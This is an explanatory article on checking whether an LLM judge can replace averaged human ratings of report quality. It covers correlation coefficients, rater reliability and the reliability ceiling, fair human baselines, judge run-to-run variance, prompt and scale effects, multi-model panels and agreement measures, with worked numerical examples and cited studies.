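# Agreement between LLM judges and average human raters on the overall quality of written reports

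## What an LLM judge is asked to replace

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, prompted to score or compare pieces of writing. Researchers and companies use LLM judges where they would once have paid people to read and rate. They usually first have both people and the judge rate a sample of the writing. If the two sets of scores correlate reasonably well, they use the judge without the people. How much this check proves depends heavily on whose ratings were used and on what the judge will do afterwards.

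The judge receives a prompt that contains the text to rate, some instructions and often a rubric, which is a written list of the qualities that count and how to score them. It writes a short assessment and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a script can extract. The verdict may be a score for one text, such as 7 out of 10, or a choice between two texts. Comparing every pair in a set of twenty reports takes 190 comparisons, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever text comes first. Scoring the same set takes only twenty judgments, but scores can miss a small difference between two good reports and may shift when the user swaps in a newer model.

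People accept this mostly because LLM judges are cheaper. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites rough figures from earlier studies of $1,000 or more and days of work for human evaluation of a thousand items, compared with $10 to $50 and hours for an LLM judge. Human evaluation costs even more when the reports are long. If a careful reading takes 45 minutes, three raters who each read twenty reports spend 45 hours in total.

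The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had six chatbots answer the 80 questions of a new test, MT-Bench, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two humans.

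That result did a lot to make the practice respectable, but broader tests soon gave mixed results. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o did best on graded ratings, with an average correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, but its correlation ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

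The variation persists with newer models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 LLMs with a statistical test of whether a model can replace one human rater without disrupting the agreement among the rest. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompting technique for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

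### The average rater and overall quality

The "average human rater" is an arithmetic mean. Several people, called the panel, score the same report, and the average of their scores is the panel mean for that report. If three raters give 5, 7 and 9, the panel mean is 7. It is also 7 if all three give a 7, so the mean doesn't show whether the raters disagreed. Omar and colleagues point out that some research studies the disagreement itself, and there an average would be the wrong target. The panel mean is the right target for most checks of a judge, since the user wants a single number per report and cares about what the raters have in common.

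A panel's mean rating depends on who is on the panel. Specialists and members of the public would give the same reports different average scores, and an LLM judge might agree more with one group than the other. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features that LLMs also pick up.

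Overall quality is a single score for the whole report, rather than separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy, clarity or originality. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show how much each dimension counted. Zheng and colleagues' scoring prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then requires one number from 1 to 10. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same scale but lists only helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Neither prompt sets the weight of each item. The judge and each human rater may therefore weight the items differently, and a low correlation between their scores may reflect only that difference. Collecting both overall and separate scores can help show whether it does. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about intelligence reports, had people rate its question-and-answer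 items on five dimensions and also give an overall judgment.

A rating of overall quality also depends on what the report is for and who will read it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, argues that an evaluation tool can only be adequate for a particular purpose and audience, not valid in general. A dense, exact report may deserve a 9 from an engineer and a 4 from a minister who has ten minutes to read it. If the instructions don't name the reader, each rater will imagine their own.

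### Pearson and Spearman on five reports

Nearly every published check uses two correlation coefficients. Both range from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation of the kind measured) to 1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's coefficient, written *r*, measures how close the points would lie to a straight line on a plot of the judge's scores against the panel means. For each report, take the distance of its panel mean from the average panel mean, and the distance of its judge score from the judge's average. Multiply the two distances, add up the products over all reports, and divide by a term that removes the units:

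$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the panel mean of report $i$, $y_i$ is the judge's score for it, and the bars mark averages over all the reports.

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ (rho), is the same calculation on ranks. The lowest-scoring report gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, separately for panel and judge. When no two reports tie there is a shortcut, with $d_i$ for the difference between a report's two ranks and $n$ for the number of reports:

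$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

When reports tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and one has to use the full Pearson formula on the ranks. Ties are common because a judge that scores twenty reports in whole numbers from 1 to 10 has to give some of them the same score.

Take five invented reports. The panel means average 6 and the judge's scores average 7.

| Report | Panel mean | Judge score | Distances from average | Product | Ranks (panel, judge) | Squared rank difference |
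|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | −3, −3 | 9 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 8 | −1, +1 | −1 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 6 | +1, −1 | −1 | 4, 2 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 10 | +3, +3 | 9 | 5, 5 | 0 |

The products add up to 16. The squared distances add up to 20 for the panel and 20 for the judge, so *r* = 16 / √(20 × 20) = 0.80. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.60.

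The coefficients differ because the panel and the judge agree on the best and worst reports, which count most in Pearson's formula because their scores are far from the average. The judge puts the middle three reports in the reverse of the panel's order. This lowers Spearman's coefficient more, because it uses only ranks and ignores the distance between scores. Neither coefficient reflects that the judge scores one point higher than the panel on average, since adding the same number to every judge score would leave both unchanged.

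### Twenty reports and a correlation of 0.40

In a more realistic case, three people read the same twenty reports for an organisation and give each one an overall score from 1 to 10. The organisation averages the three scores for each report into a panel mean. An LLM judge then scores the same reports on the same scale, and its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with the panel means. The organisation must decide whether the judge can replace the raters.

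A correlation of 0.40 looks modest. A straight line through the judge's scores accounts for 16% of the variance in the panel means (0.40 squared). If both sets of scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the judge and the panel will put a random pair of reports in the same order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is about 120 of the 190 possible pairs. These figures assume that the true correlation is 0.40, but with only twenty reports, the confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the data) is wide.

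Some of the gap between 0.40 and 1 is due to the judge, and some is due to noise in the human ratings. Three other raters would have produced different panel means, and the same three might have done so on another day. How much this matters depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between reports.

Human ratings are often noisy in published checks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people and an LLM judge score a sample of participants' work on three tasks. The judge's correlation with the mean of the three raters averaged 0.301, ranging from 0.156 for inventing acronyms to 0.575 for image generation. The low average may partly reflect the subjective rubrics, and the paper treats the raters' agreement with one another as the practical ceiling for any automated scorer. A judge can get somewhat above that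 level when compared with the mean of three raters, because the mean is steadier than a single rater's scores. In *GeopoliticalQA*, the best judge reached a Spearman correlation of up to 0.43 with a human on the overall judgment, and the closest pair of humans reached 0.42. Where humans agree only that much, a judge with a correlation of 0.40 could be doing about as well as a person.

Noise can also make a judge look good. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which covers training medical students with simulated patients, tested a judge on 12 dialogues, each scored by two raters. The judge's coherence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the human average, but the two raters' agreement with each other on coherence was −0.04, on a measure where 0 means no agreement. Either the raters agreed more than such a small sample could show, or the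 0.76 is due to chance.

More raters would reduce the noise but not a bias they all share. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that humans and LLMs may appear aligned because similar biases affect both. If the three raters and the judge all favor polished prose, the correlation goes up whether or not the polished reports are any good.

### Three jobs for the same judge

Organisations mean at least three quite different jobs when they talk about replacing raters, and whether 0.40 is enough depends on the job.

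One use of human ratings is to rank the systems that write the reports, such as two language models or four teams of analysts. The ranking depends only on each system's average score, so a judge that is wrong about many single reports can still rank the systems correctly, provided its errors affect all systems equally. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this on 4,000 matchups between nine chatbots, each with one human vote. All five judges agreed poorly with the votes on single matchups, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet two of the judges ranked the chatbots almost as the voters did, with only two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The worst judge had fifteen pairs wrong. Someone who wants to use a judge for ranking therefore needs to compare its ranking with the human one, using several reports from each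 of several systems. Twenty reports with no record of which system wrote each one cannot provide that check, even if the judge's scores correlate highly with the human ratings.

Accepting or rejecting individual reports requires a more accurate judge, because errors don't average out across reports. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) try to estimate which individual verdicts are reliable, so that a person can review the doubtful ones. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the majority vote of 17 LLM judges contradicted the human label in 34% of cases. Even in the half that their method marked as safest, the error rate was about 20%. If reports must reach a pass mark, the level of the scores matters as well as their order. With a pass mark of 7, the panel in the five-report example accepts D and E, while the judge accepts B, C and E, even though their scores have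 a Pearson correlation of 0.80.

The judge's remaining job is to supply a score to optimise. A writer may revise a report until the score stops rising, or a company may generate fifty drafts and keep the one that scores highest. Developers also train models on such scores, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which used an LLM judge's rubric scores as the reward. Optimised reports are produced to score well with this particular judge, unlike the original twenty, so they can exploit any quirk in its scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several judges agreed with a reference judge, itself a language model, on a fixed test set, then trained models on the judges' scores. Agreement on the test set was a poor predictor of how useful each judge was in training. Anyone who plans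 to optimise against the judge therefore needs human ratings of the optimised reports.

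## Collecting the human ratings and the judge's ratings

The check starts with a sample of reports that resembles the ones the judge will score later, because the range of quality in the sample has a large effect on every correlation. Suppose that the real differences between the twenty reports have a variance of 1.0 on the 1 to 10 scale, and that the noise in one rater's scores has a variance of 1.5. The reliability of one rater's scores is then 0.40 (1.0 / 2.5). If the organisation swaps in some very bad and some very good reports, so that the variance of real quality rises to 4, reliability rises to 0.73 (4 / 5.5), although the noise in each rater's scores hasn't changed. The judge's correlation will probably rise too, but that doesn't help someone who will use the judge on competent drafts from one team.

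A sample of reports that are nearly equal in quality tends to lower the correlation. In *GeopoliticalQA*, most items got the top mark on a three-point scale, so there were few differences for the raters to agree about. A random sample of the organisation's recent work is usually the safest choice, even if the resulting correlation is disappointing.

The human ratings should also be absent from the model's training data. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to collecting word ratings from LLMs, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's training data may include published human ratings and that the model may do worse on items that nobody has rated. The same could happen with reports whose reviews are online.

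### Who rates, and what they see

The raters should come from the group whose opinion the judge has to predict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured rater agreement on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had scored on four dimensions. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.80 among the experts for factual consistency but only 0.40 for relevance, and about 0.5 among the crowd workers on every dimension. Between the two groups it never exceeded 0.25, so an average of all eight scores would have represented neither group.

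Raters with a stake in the reports are a poor choice. The raters in *GeopoliticalQA* were the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had helped design the system whose output they scored. The paper acknowledges that this may have raised the scores.

Each report needs at least two raters, because a single score gives no way to separate noise from quality. Preferably, every rater scores every report. If a generous rater scores the first ten reports and a strict one scores the other ten, the first ten get higher averages even if they are no better, and a judge that scores all twenty correctly will look worse than it is. When every rater scores every report, a strict rater lowers all the averages by the same amount, which leaves their correlation with the judge's scores unchanged. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score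 all 150 items, in shuffled order to limit the effects of fatigue and of the preceding item. With larger samples, it may only be practical for raters to share some of the items. In *GeopoliticalQA*, three raters each scored about 150 items, including 100 that all three scored.

Raters should not see the judge's scores, one another's scores or the name of the report's author. In *ViDR*, a paper on a system that writes illustrated research reports, Shi, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid the systems' names from their three annotators but showed them the judge's scores and reasons. The annotators called 69% of the scores reasonable and another 24% partly reasonable, which the paper combines as 93.1% acceptable. That figure doesn't show how close the annotators' own scores would have been to the judge's, because someone who would have given a report 3 out of 5 may well accept a 4 that comes with a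 decent explanation.

Conde and colleagues recommend a new, independent query for every item, because a model's earlier answers in a conversation affect its later ones. The prompt should also leave out human scores, except those for example reports outside the test sample. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) set aside 99 of 600 sentences on one task and 79 of 600 on another to draw prompt examples from, and tested the judges only on the rest.

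The human raters and the LLM judge should get the same rubric, scale, background documents and description of the intended reader. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) did this with essays for the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers using the same question, official grading rules, model answer and candidate's essay. Agreement among the examiners, measured by alpha, was only 0.36, but nearly all the disagreement came from one question. Alpha was −0.34 on the five answers to that question and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two. The examiners disagreed because the rules don't specify how to grade a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the law. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave scores between 6 and 8 and the third gave a 1 or a 2.

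Since everyone had the same documents, the researchers could trace the disagreement to a gap in the rules. An organisation can look for such gaps by having its raters score three or four spare reports and discuss their scores before the real ratings begin. Akarajaradwong and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to see how examiners differ in practice. A trial round can remove too much disagreement. Clearer instructions improve the ratings, but if one rater just gives in to the other two, the panel looks more reliable and the organisation loses an opinion it may have needed.

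### Reliability of one rater and of the panel mean

Researchers usually estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), but many papers include no estimate of reliability. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey in which only 18% of 135 papers analyzed agreement between raters.

To calculate an ICC, arrange the human scores in a table with a row for each of the $n$ reports and a column for each of the $k$ raters. An analysis of variance, which any statistics package can run, splits the variation in the table into three "mean squares". $MS_I$ is $k$ times the variance of the reports' averages. $MS_R$ is $n$ times the variance of the raters' averages. $MS_E$ measures what remains after subtracting the effects of report and rater, and it stands for noise. The reliability of a single rater is then

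$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

and the reliability of the mean of all $k$ raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I}$$

In the running example, suppose $MS_I$ is 4.5 and $MS_E$ is 1.5. The reliability of one rater is then 3 / 7.5 = 0.40, and the reliability of the panel mean is 3 / 4.5 = 0.67.

These formulas do not count differences in strictness between raters as error. This is fine when every rater scores every report and the organisation only wants a correlation. If the level of the scores matters, for example because of a pass mark, it should use the "absolute agreement" version that Li and colleagues report. This version counts differences in strictness as error by adding $k(MS_R - MS_E)/n$ to the denominator of the single-rater formula. If the three raters' average scores are 5, 6 and 7, $MS_R$ is 20 and the single-rater figure drops from 0.40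 to 0.29. When different raters score different reports, differences in strictness add noise to the panel means. The right version is then the "one-way" ICC, which cannot separate these differences from other rating error.

Published ICCs are easy to misread because papers label these versions differently and sometimes give only the figure for the average. Li and colleagues found a reliability of 0.90 for the average of twelve people's ratings of answers from MT-Bench. This implies a reliability of about 0.43 for one person, close to the figure in the running example.

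The conversion uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters from the reliability $\rho_1$ of one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_1$ = 0.40 and three raters, the formula gives 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, the same result as before. It works because averaging preserves real differences between reports but partly cancels independent noise. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found single-rater reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55 on its three criteria and judged the averaged ratings acceptable. Averaging three raters with those reliabilities would give a reliability between 0.74 and 0.78.

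### The reliability ceiling

Because the panel mean is noisy, even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate perfectly with it. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of raters like these three would remove the noise. A judge that matched that average exactly would have an expected correlation with the three-rater panel's mean equal to the square root of the panel's reliability. This value, √0.67 = 0.82, is the reliability ceiling.

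| Raters per report | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Going from three raters to six doubles the cost but raises the ceiling on agreement only from 0.82 to 0.89. The extra money could instead pay for three raters on each of another twenty reports, which is usually a better way to learn how good the judge is.

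Dividing the judge's correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of how well it would correlate with a noise-free panel mean. This is the correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_k}} = \frac{0.40}{0.82} = 0.49$$

So noise in the panel's ratings explains only a small part of the gap between 0.40 and 1. A fuller correction also divides by the square root of the judge's own reliability. That is useful for studying what LLMs can do in principle, but the judge's noise will affect the ratings the organisation uses, so the organisation should not correct for it.

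The ceiling can be much lower. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings grouped by occupation. It randomly split the raters into two halves 200 times and correlated the halves' average ratings. The median correlation was 0.049. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.093 for the full set of ratings, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. A judge with a correlation of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible here, even though it would look poor beside most published results. However, the paper gives an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the correlation between halves, which corresponds to a ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40. It also cautions that the calculation mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks in an occupation, so it can't replace having several people rate the same response.

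With twenty reports, the ceiling is very uncertain too. For three raters and an estimated single-rater reliability of 0.40, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.67. The reliability of the panel mean could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.86, and the ceiling anywhere from 0.55 to 0.93. The corrected correlation therefore ranges from 0.43 to 0.73, and that range ignores the uncertainty in the observed correlation of 0.40. Anyone who publishes a corrected correlation should print the uncorrected one next to it.

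The correction also assumes that the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the judge's errors. If all three raters share a taste, such as a liking for polished prose, the ICC counts its effect on their ratings as a real difference between reports.

### A fair human baseline

A correlation of 0.40 is easier to interpret if we know how well a person would have done. The obvious comparison is with the average correlation between pairs of raters, which is also about 0.40 in the example. By this comparison, the judge appears to be as good as a human.

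That comparison favors the judge, because its correlation of 0.40 is with the mean of three people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's. Its expected correlation with a single rater's scores would be only 0.31.

The usual remedy is to leave one rater out. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes correlating each rater's scores with the mean of all the other raters, then averaging the results. In the example, each rater is compared with the mean of the other two. The expected correlation is √(0.40 × 0.57) = 0.48, where 0.40 is the reliability of one rater and 0.57 is the reliability of a mean of two. The judge must be compared with the same three pairs of raters, which lowers its expected correlation from 0.40 against the mean of all three raters to 0.37 against a mean of two.

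The Spearman-Brown formula lets us compare a human and the judge on equal terms against the average of any number of raters, which helps when a published paper doesn't release individual scores.

| Scores to predict | A human rater | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Mean of two other raters | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mean of three other raters | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Noise-free mean | 0.63 | 0.49 |

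In every row the judge's figure is about 77% of the human figure. Its scores are therefore as informative as those of a person with a reliability of 0.24 (0.49 squared), compared with 0.40 for the actual raters. These are expected values, and with twenty reports, chance can easily create a gap of 0.11 or hide a real one.

The opposite mistake is to correlate each rater with a panel mean that includes their own score. The expected correlation is then 0.77, because each rater is partly being compared with themselves, and almost any judge will look bad in comparison.

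Conde and colleagues note that models have sometimes correlated better with the human average than individual people did, and suggest that a model may capture part of the "wisdom of the crowd". This is plausible, since models learn from the writing of many people. But the higher correlation is evidence for it only if the model and each person were compared with the same average, calculated without that person's scores. Tests of whether a model can replace a rater, such as the one Omar and colleagues used, also leave one rater out.

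*GeopoliticalQA* is an example of a low human baseline. Its three raters and its judges used the same rubric, with scores from 1 to 3. On the overall judgment, the raters' average Cohen's kappa was 0.28. All three gave the same score to 54% of the shared items. At least two agreed on 98%, compared with the 78% expected if they had picked scores at random. One rater was consistently stricter than the other two.

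On the overall judgment, the best judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with a single human about as well as the closest pair of humans agreed with each other (0.43 against 0.42). Both figures involve individual humans, so the judge gained no advantage from averaging. It may have gained some from selection, because GPT-5.4 was the best of three candidate models on the same items and 0.43 was its highest result. Over all six ratings together, it gave exactly the same score as one rater slightly more often than the other humans did (80% against 78%), but matched the other two raters less often (63% against 69%, and 75% against 79%). That is a respectable result, but the humans' agreement with each other on the overall judgment was low.

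### Repeated runs of the judge

An LLM usually picks each word partly at random, so the same judge may score the same report differently on a second run. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times on identical inputs. When the models marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, their agreement with themselves ranged from an alpha of 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen3. When they chose the better of two MT-Bench conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

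In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, though many pairs got the same verdict every time. This was a hard test because the two answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

Scores for whole reports may be steadier. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score research reports three times each on a scale from 1 to 5. For 99% of the reports, the three overall scores were within half a point of each other. This is partly because the overall score was an average of five dimension scores, which smooths out noise, and partly because the reports came from systems of very different quality. On a set of similar reports, a difference of half a point could easily change their ranking.

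The cheapest remedy is to run the judge several times and average the scores. Suppose that two runs of the judge on the twenty reports correlate at 0.70, and that a single run correlates at 0.40 with the panel. By Spearman-Brown, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.92, and its expected correlation with the panel is 0.46. More runs could not raise that expected correlation above 0.48. If an organisation validates the average of five runs, the result applies only if it also averages five runs when it uses the judge afterwards.

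Turning off the judge's random sampling works less well than combining several runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority verdict of three runs matched the human labels better than a typical single run, with accuracy rising from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3 and from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek model. With sampling turned off, accuracy was slightly below that of a typical run for all three models. The model then always gives its most likely answer, so its scores are repeatable but may still be wrong. Some providers report the probability that the model assigned to each possible score. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the organisation can record the weighted average, 7.4, which gives much of the benefit of repeated runs from a single call and breaks many ties.

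### Scale, prompt and model

Researchers disagree about which scale suits an LLM judge best. Li and colleagues had twelve people and six LLMs score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human and the average LLM, measured by an absolute-agreement ICC, was highest on the 0 to 5 scale (0.85) and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale (0.81). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did slightly better. After conversion to a 7-point scale, their judges' average error was 0.44 points when they rated sentences from 0 to 1 with decimals or from 0 to 100, and 0.55 points when they used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3.

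This may be because Li and colleagues changed the scale for the humans as well, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters always used 1 to 7. Neither result gives much guidance for reports. On the MT-Bench answers, the closest thing to a report in Li and colleagues' data, the 0 to 10 scale came out best, at 0.57 against 0.52 for 0 to 5, but with only 25 items. The organisation has no strong reason to abandon its scale of 1 to 10.

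However, a bad scale can distort a judge's ratings. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments, changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating for the sentences by as much as 0.93 points out of 7. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problem, probably because judges treated its zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

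The effect of wording also depends on the task. More detailed prompts made almost no difference when the same judges rated how positive or negative a sentence was, but improved agreement on toxicity, where humans also disagreed more. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Ratings of overall quality are subjective, so anyone checking a report judge should expect its ratings to vary somewhat with the prompt.

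The choice of model mattered most in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests of ten models, but no model was reliably the best. GLM-5.3 ranked first on toxicity with four combinations of prompt and scale and ninth with two others. If the organisation tries many combinations on the twenty reports and publishes the best one, some of that combination's advantage will be luck. It should choose the model, prompt, scale and number of runs using other reports, and write them down before looking at the twenty.

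### Why several models are not a panel

Since three humans are better than one, it seems natural to replace the single judge with several models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a task with an unusually good human standard. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. Kohli recorded where each model departed from the human majority and calculated how strongly the models' errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

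$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With errors this similar, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By the same formula, groups of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

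Using models from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, and a panel with only the best model from each family did worse on this measure than the panel of all nine models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but it uses the correlation between errors instead of the correlation between ratings. Spearman-Brown counts whatever the raters share as real quality, so a higher correlation between raters makes their mean more reliable. Kohli could measure errors separately because the human labels served as the right answers, and a higher correlation between those errors makes the panel less useful. Applying Spearman-Brown to a set of LLM scores would count shared mistakes as reliability.

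A second or third model can still help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models cut the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%, partly because some models rate too high and others too low. Kohli's tasks required choosing a label or the better of two answers, and models' errors may be less similar when they score long reports. Using two or three models is reasonable, but nine are probably not worth the money.

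Agreement between models doesn't show that their scores are right either. In the Thai bar exam study, three leading LLMs reached an alpha of 0.77 on the 15 answers, far above the examiners' 0.36. But on the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 LLM judges scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. The LLMs agreed because they had all applied the same reading of an ambiguous rule. An organisation that picks its judge by correlation with the panel mean will tend to choose models that score like the majority, and the judge's consistent scores will then hide the disagreement that was visible in the human scores.

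A judge can also agree closely with human raters and still have a harmful bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges that scored high on standard measures of inter-rater reliability could still produce far too many false positives, where equally good systems appear to differ. A judge that slightly favors one system's style will do so on every report, and running it more often only makes the false difference look more certain.

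## Choosing a measure of agreement and the level to measure it at

A judge can correlate perfectly with the panel and still give every report the wrong score. The table below shows five invented reports, their panel means and the scores of three judges. The generous judge adds two points to every panel mean. The compressed judge halves each report's distance from the average of 5, an extreme case of central compression (the tendency to score near the middle of the scale). The erratic judge matches the panel's average and spread but swaps the scores of A and B and of D and E.

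| Report | Panel mean | Generous judge | Compressed judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 |

The generous and compressed judges both have a Pearson correlation of 1.00 with the panel. But with a pass mark of 7, the panel accepts only E, the generous judge accepts C, D and E, and the compressed judge accepts none.

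### Nine measures for three judges

| Measure | Generous | Compressed | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Mean bias | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
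| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of pairs of reports that the judge and the panel put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five reports make ten pairs. The erratic judge puts eight in the same order as the panel and two in the opposite order, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in the same order, here 80%. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ) / 2.

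Mean bias is the judge's score minus the panel mean, averaged over the reports. Mean absolute error is the average size of that gap. Both are in points on the scale, which makes them easy to explain, but absolute error can favor a judge that gives every report a middling score. A judge that gave all five reports a 5 would have an error of 1.6, the same as the erratic judge, even though its scores couldn't separate better reports from worse ones.

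This also happens in the running example, where the panel means have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If scores are bell-shaped and the judge has no bias, a judge that correlates at 0.40 with the panel and spreads its scores as widely as the panel has an expected error of 1.07 points. Giving every report the average score has an expected error of 0.98. If the judge shrinks its spread to 40% of the panel's, its error falls to 0.90, although it still ranks the reports in the same order. A published error is therefore hard to interpret without the error of a constant guess for comparison.

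The last three measures in the table compare the judge's actual disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this for exact matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of reports with identical scores and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Plain kappa treats a near miss as a complete miss, so the generous judge gets −0.14. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights, it is

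$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between judge and panel}}{\text{average squared gap if the judge's scores were shuffled}}$$

For the generous judge, the actual squared gap is always 4 and the average after shuffling is 12, which gives 0.67. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates chance disagreement from the judge's and the panel's pooled scores. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. The absolute-agreement ICC uses the formula from the section on reliability, with the judge and the panel as the two raters.

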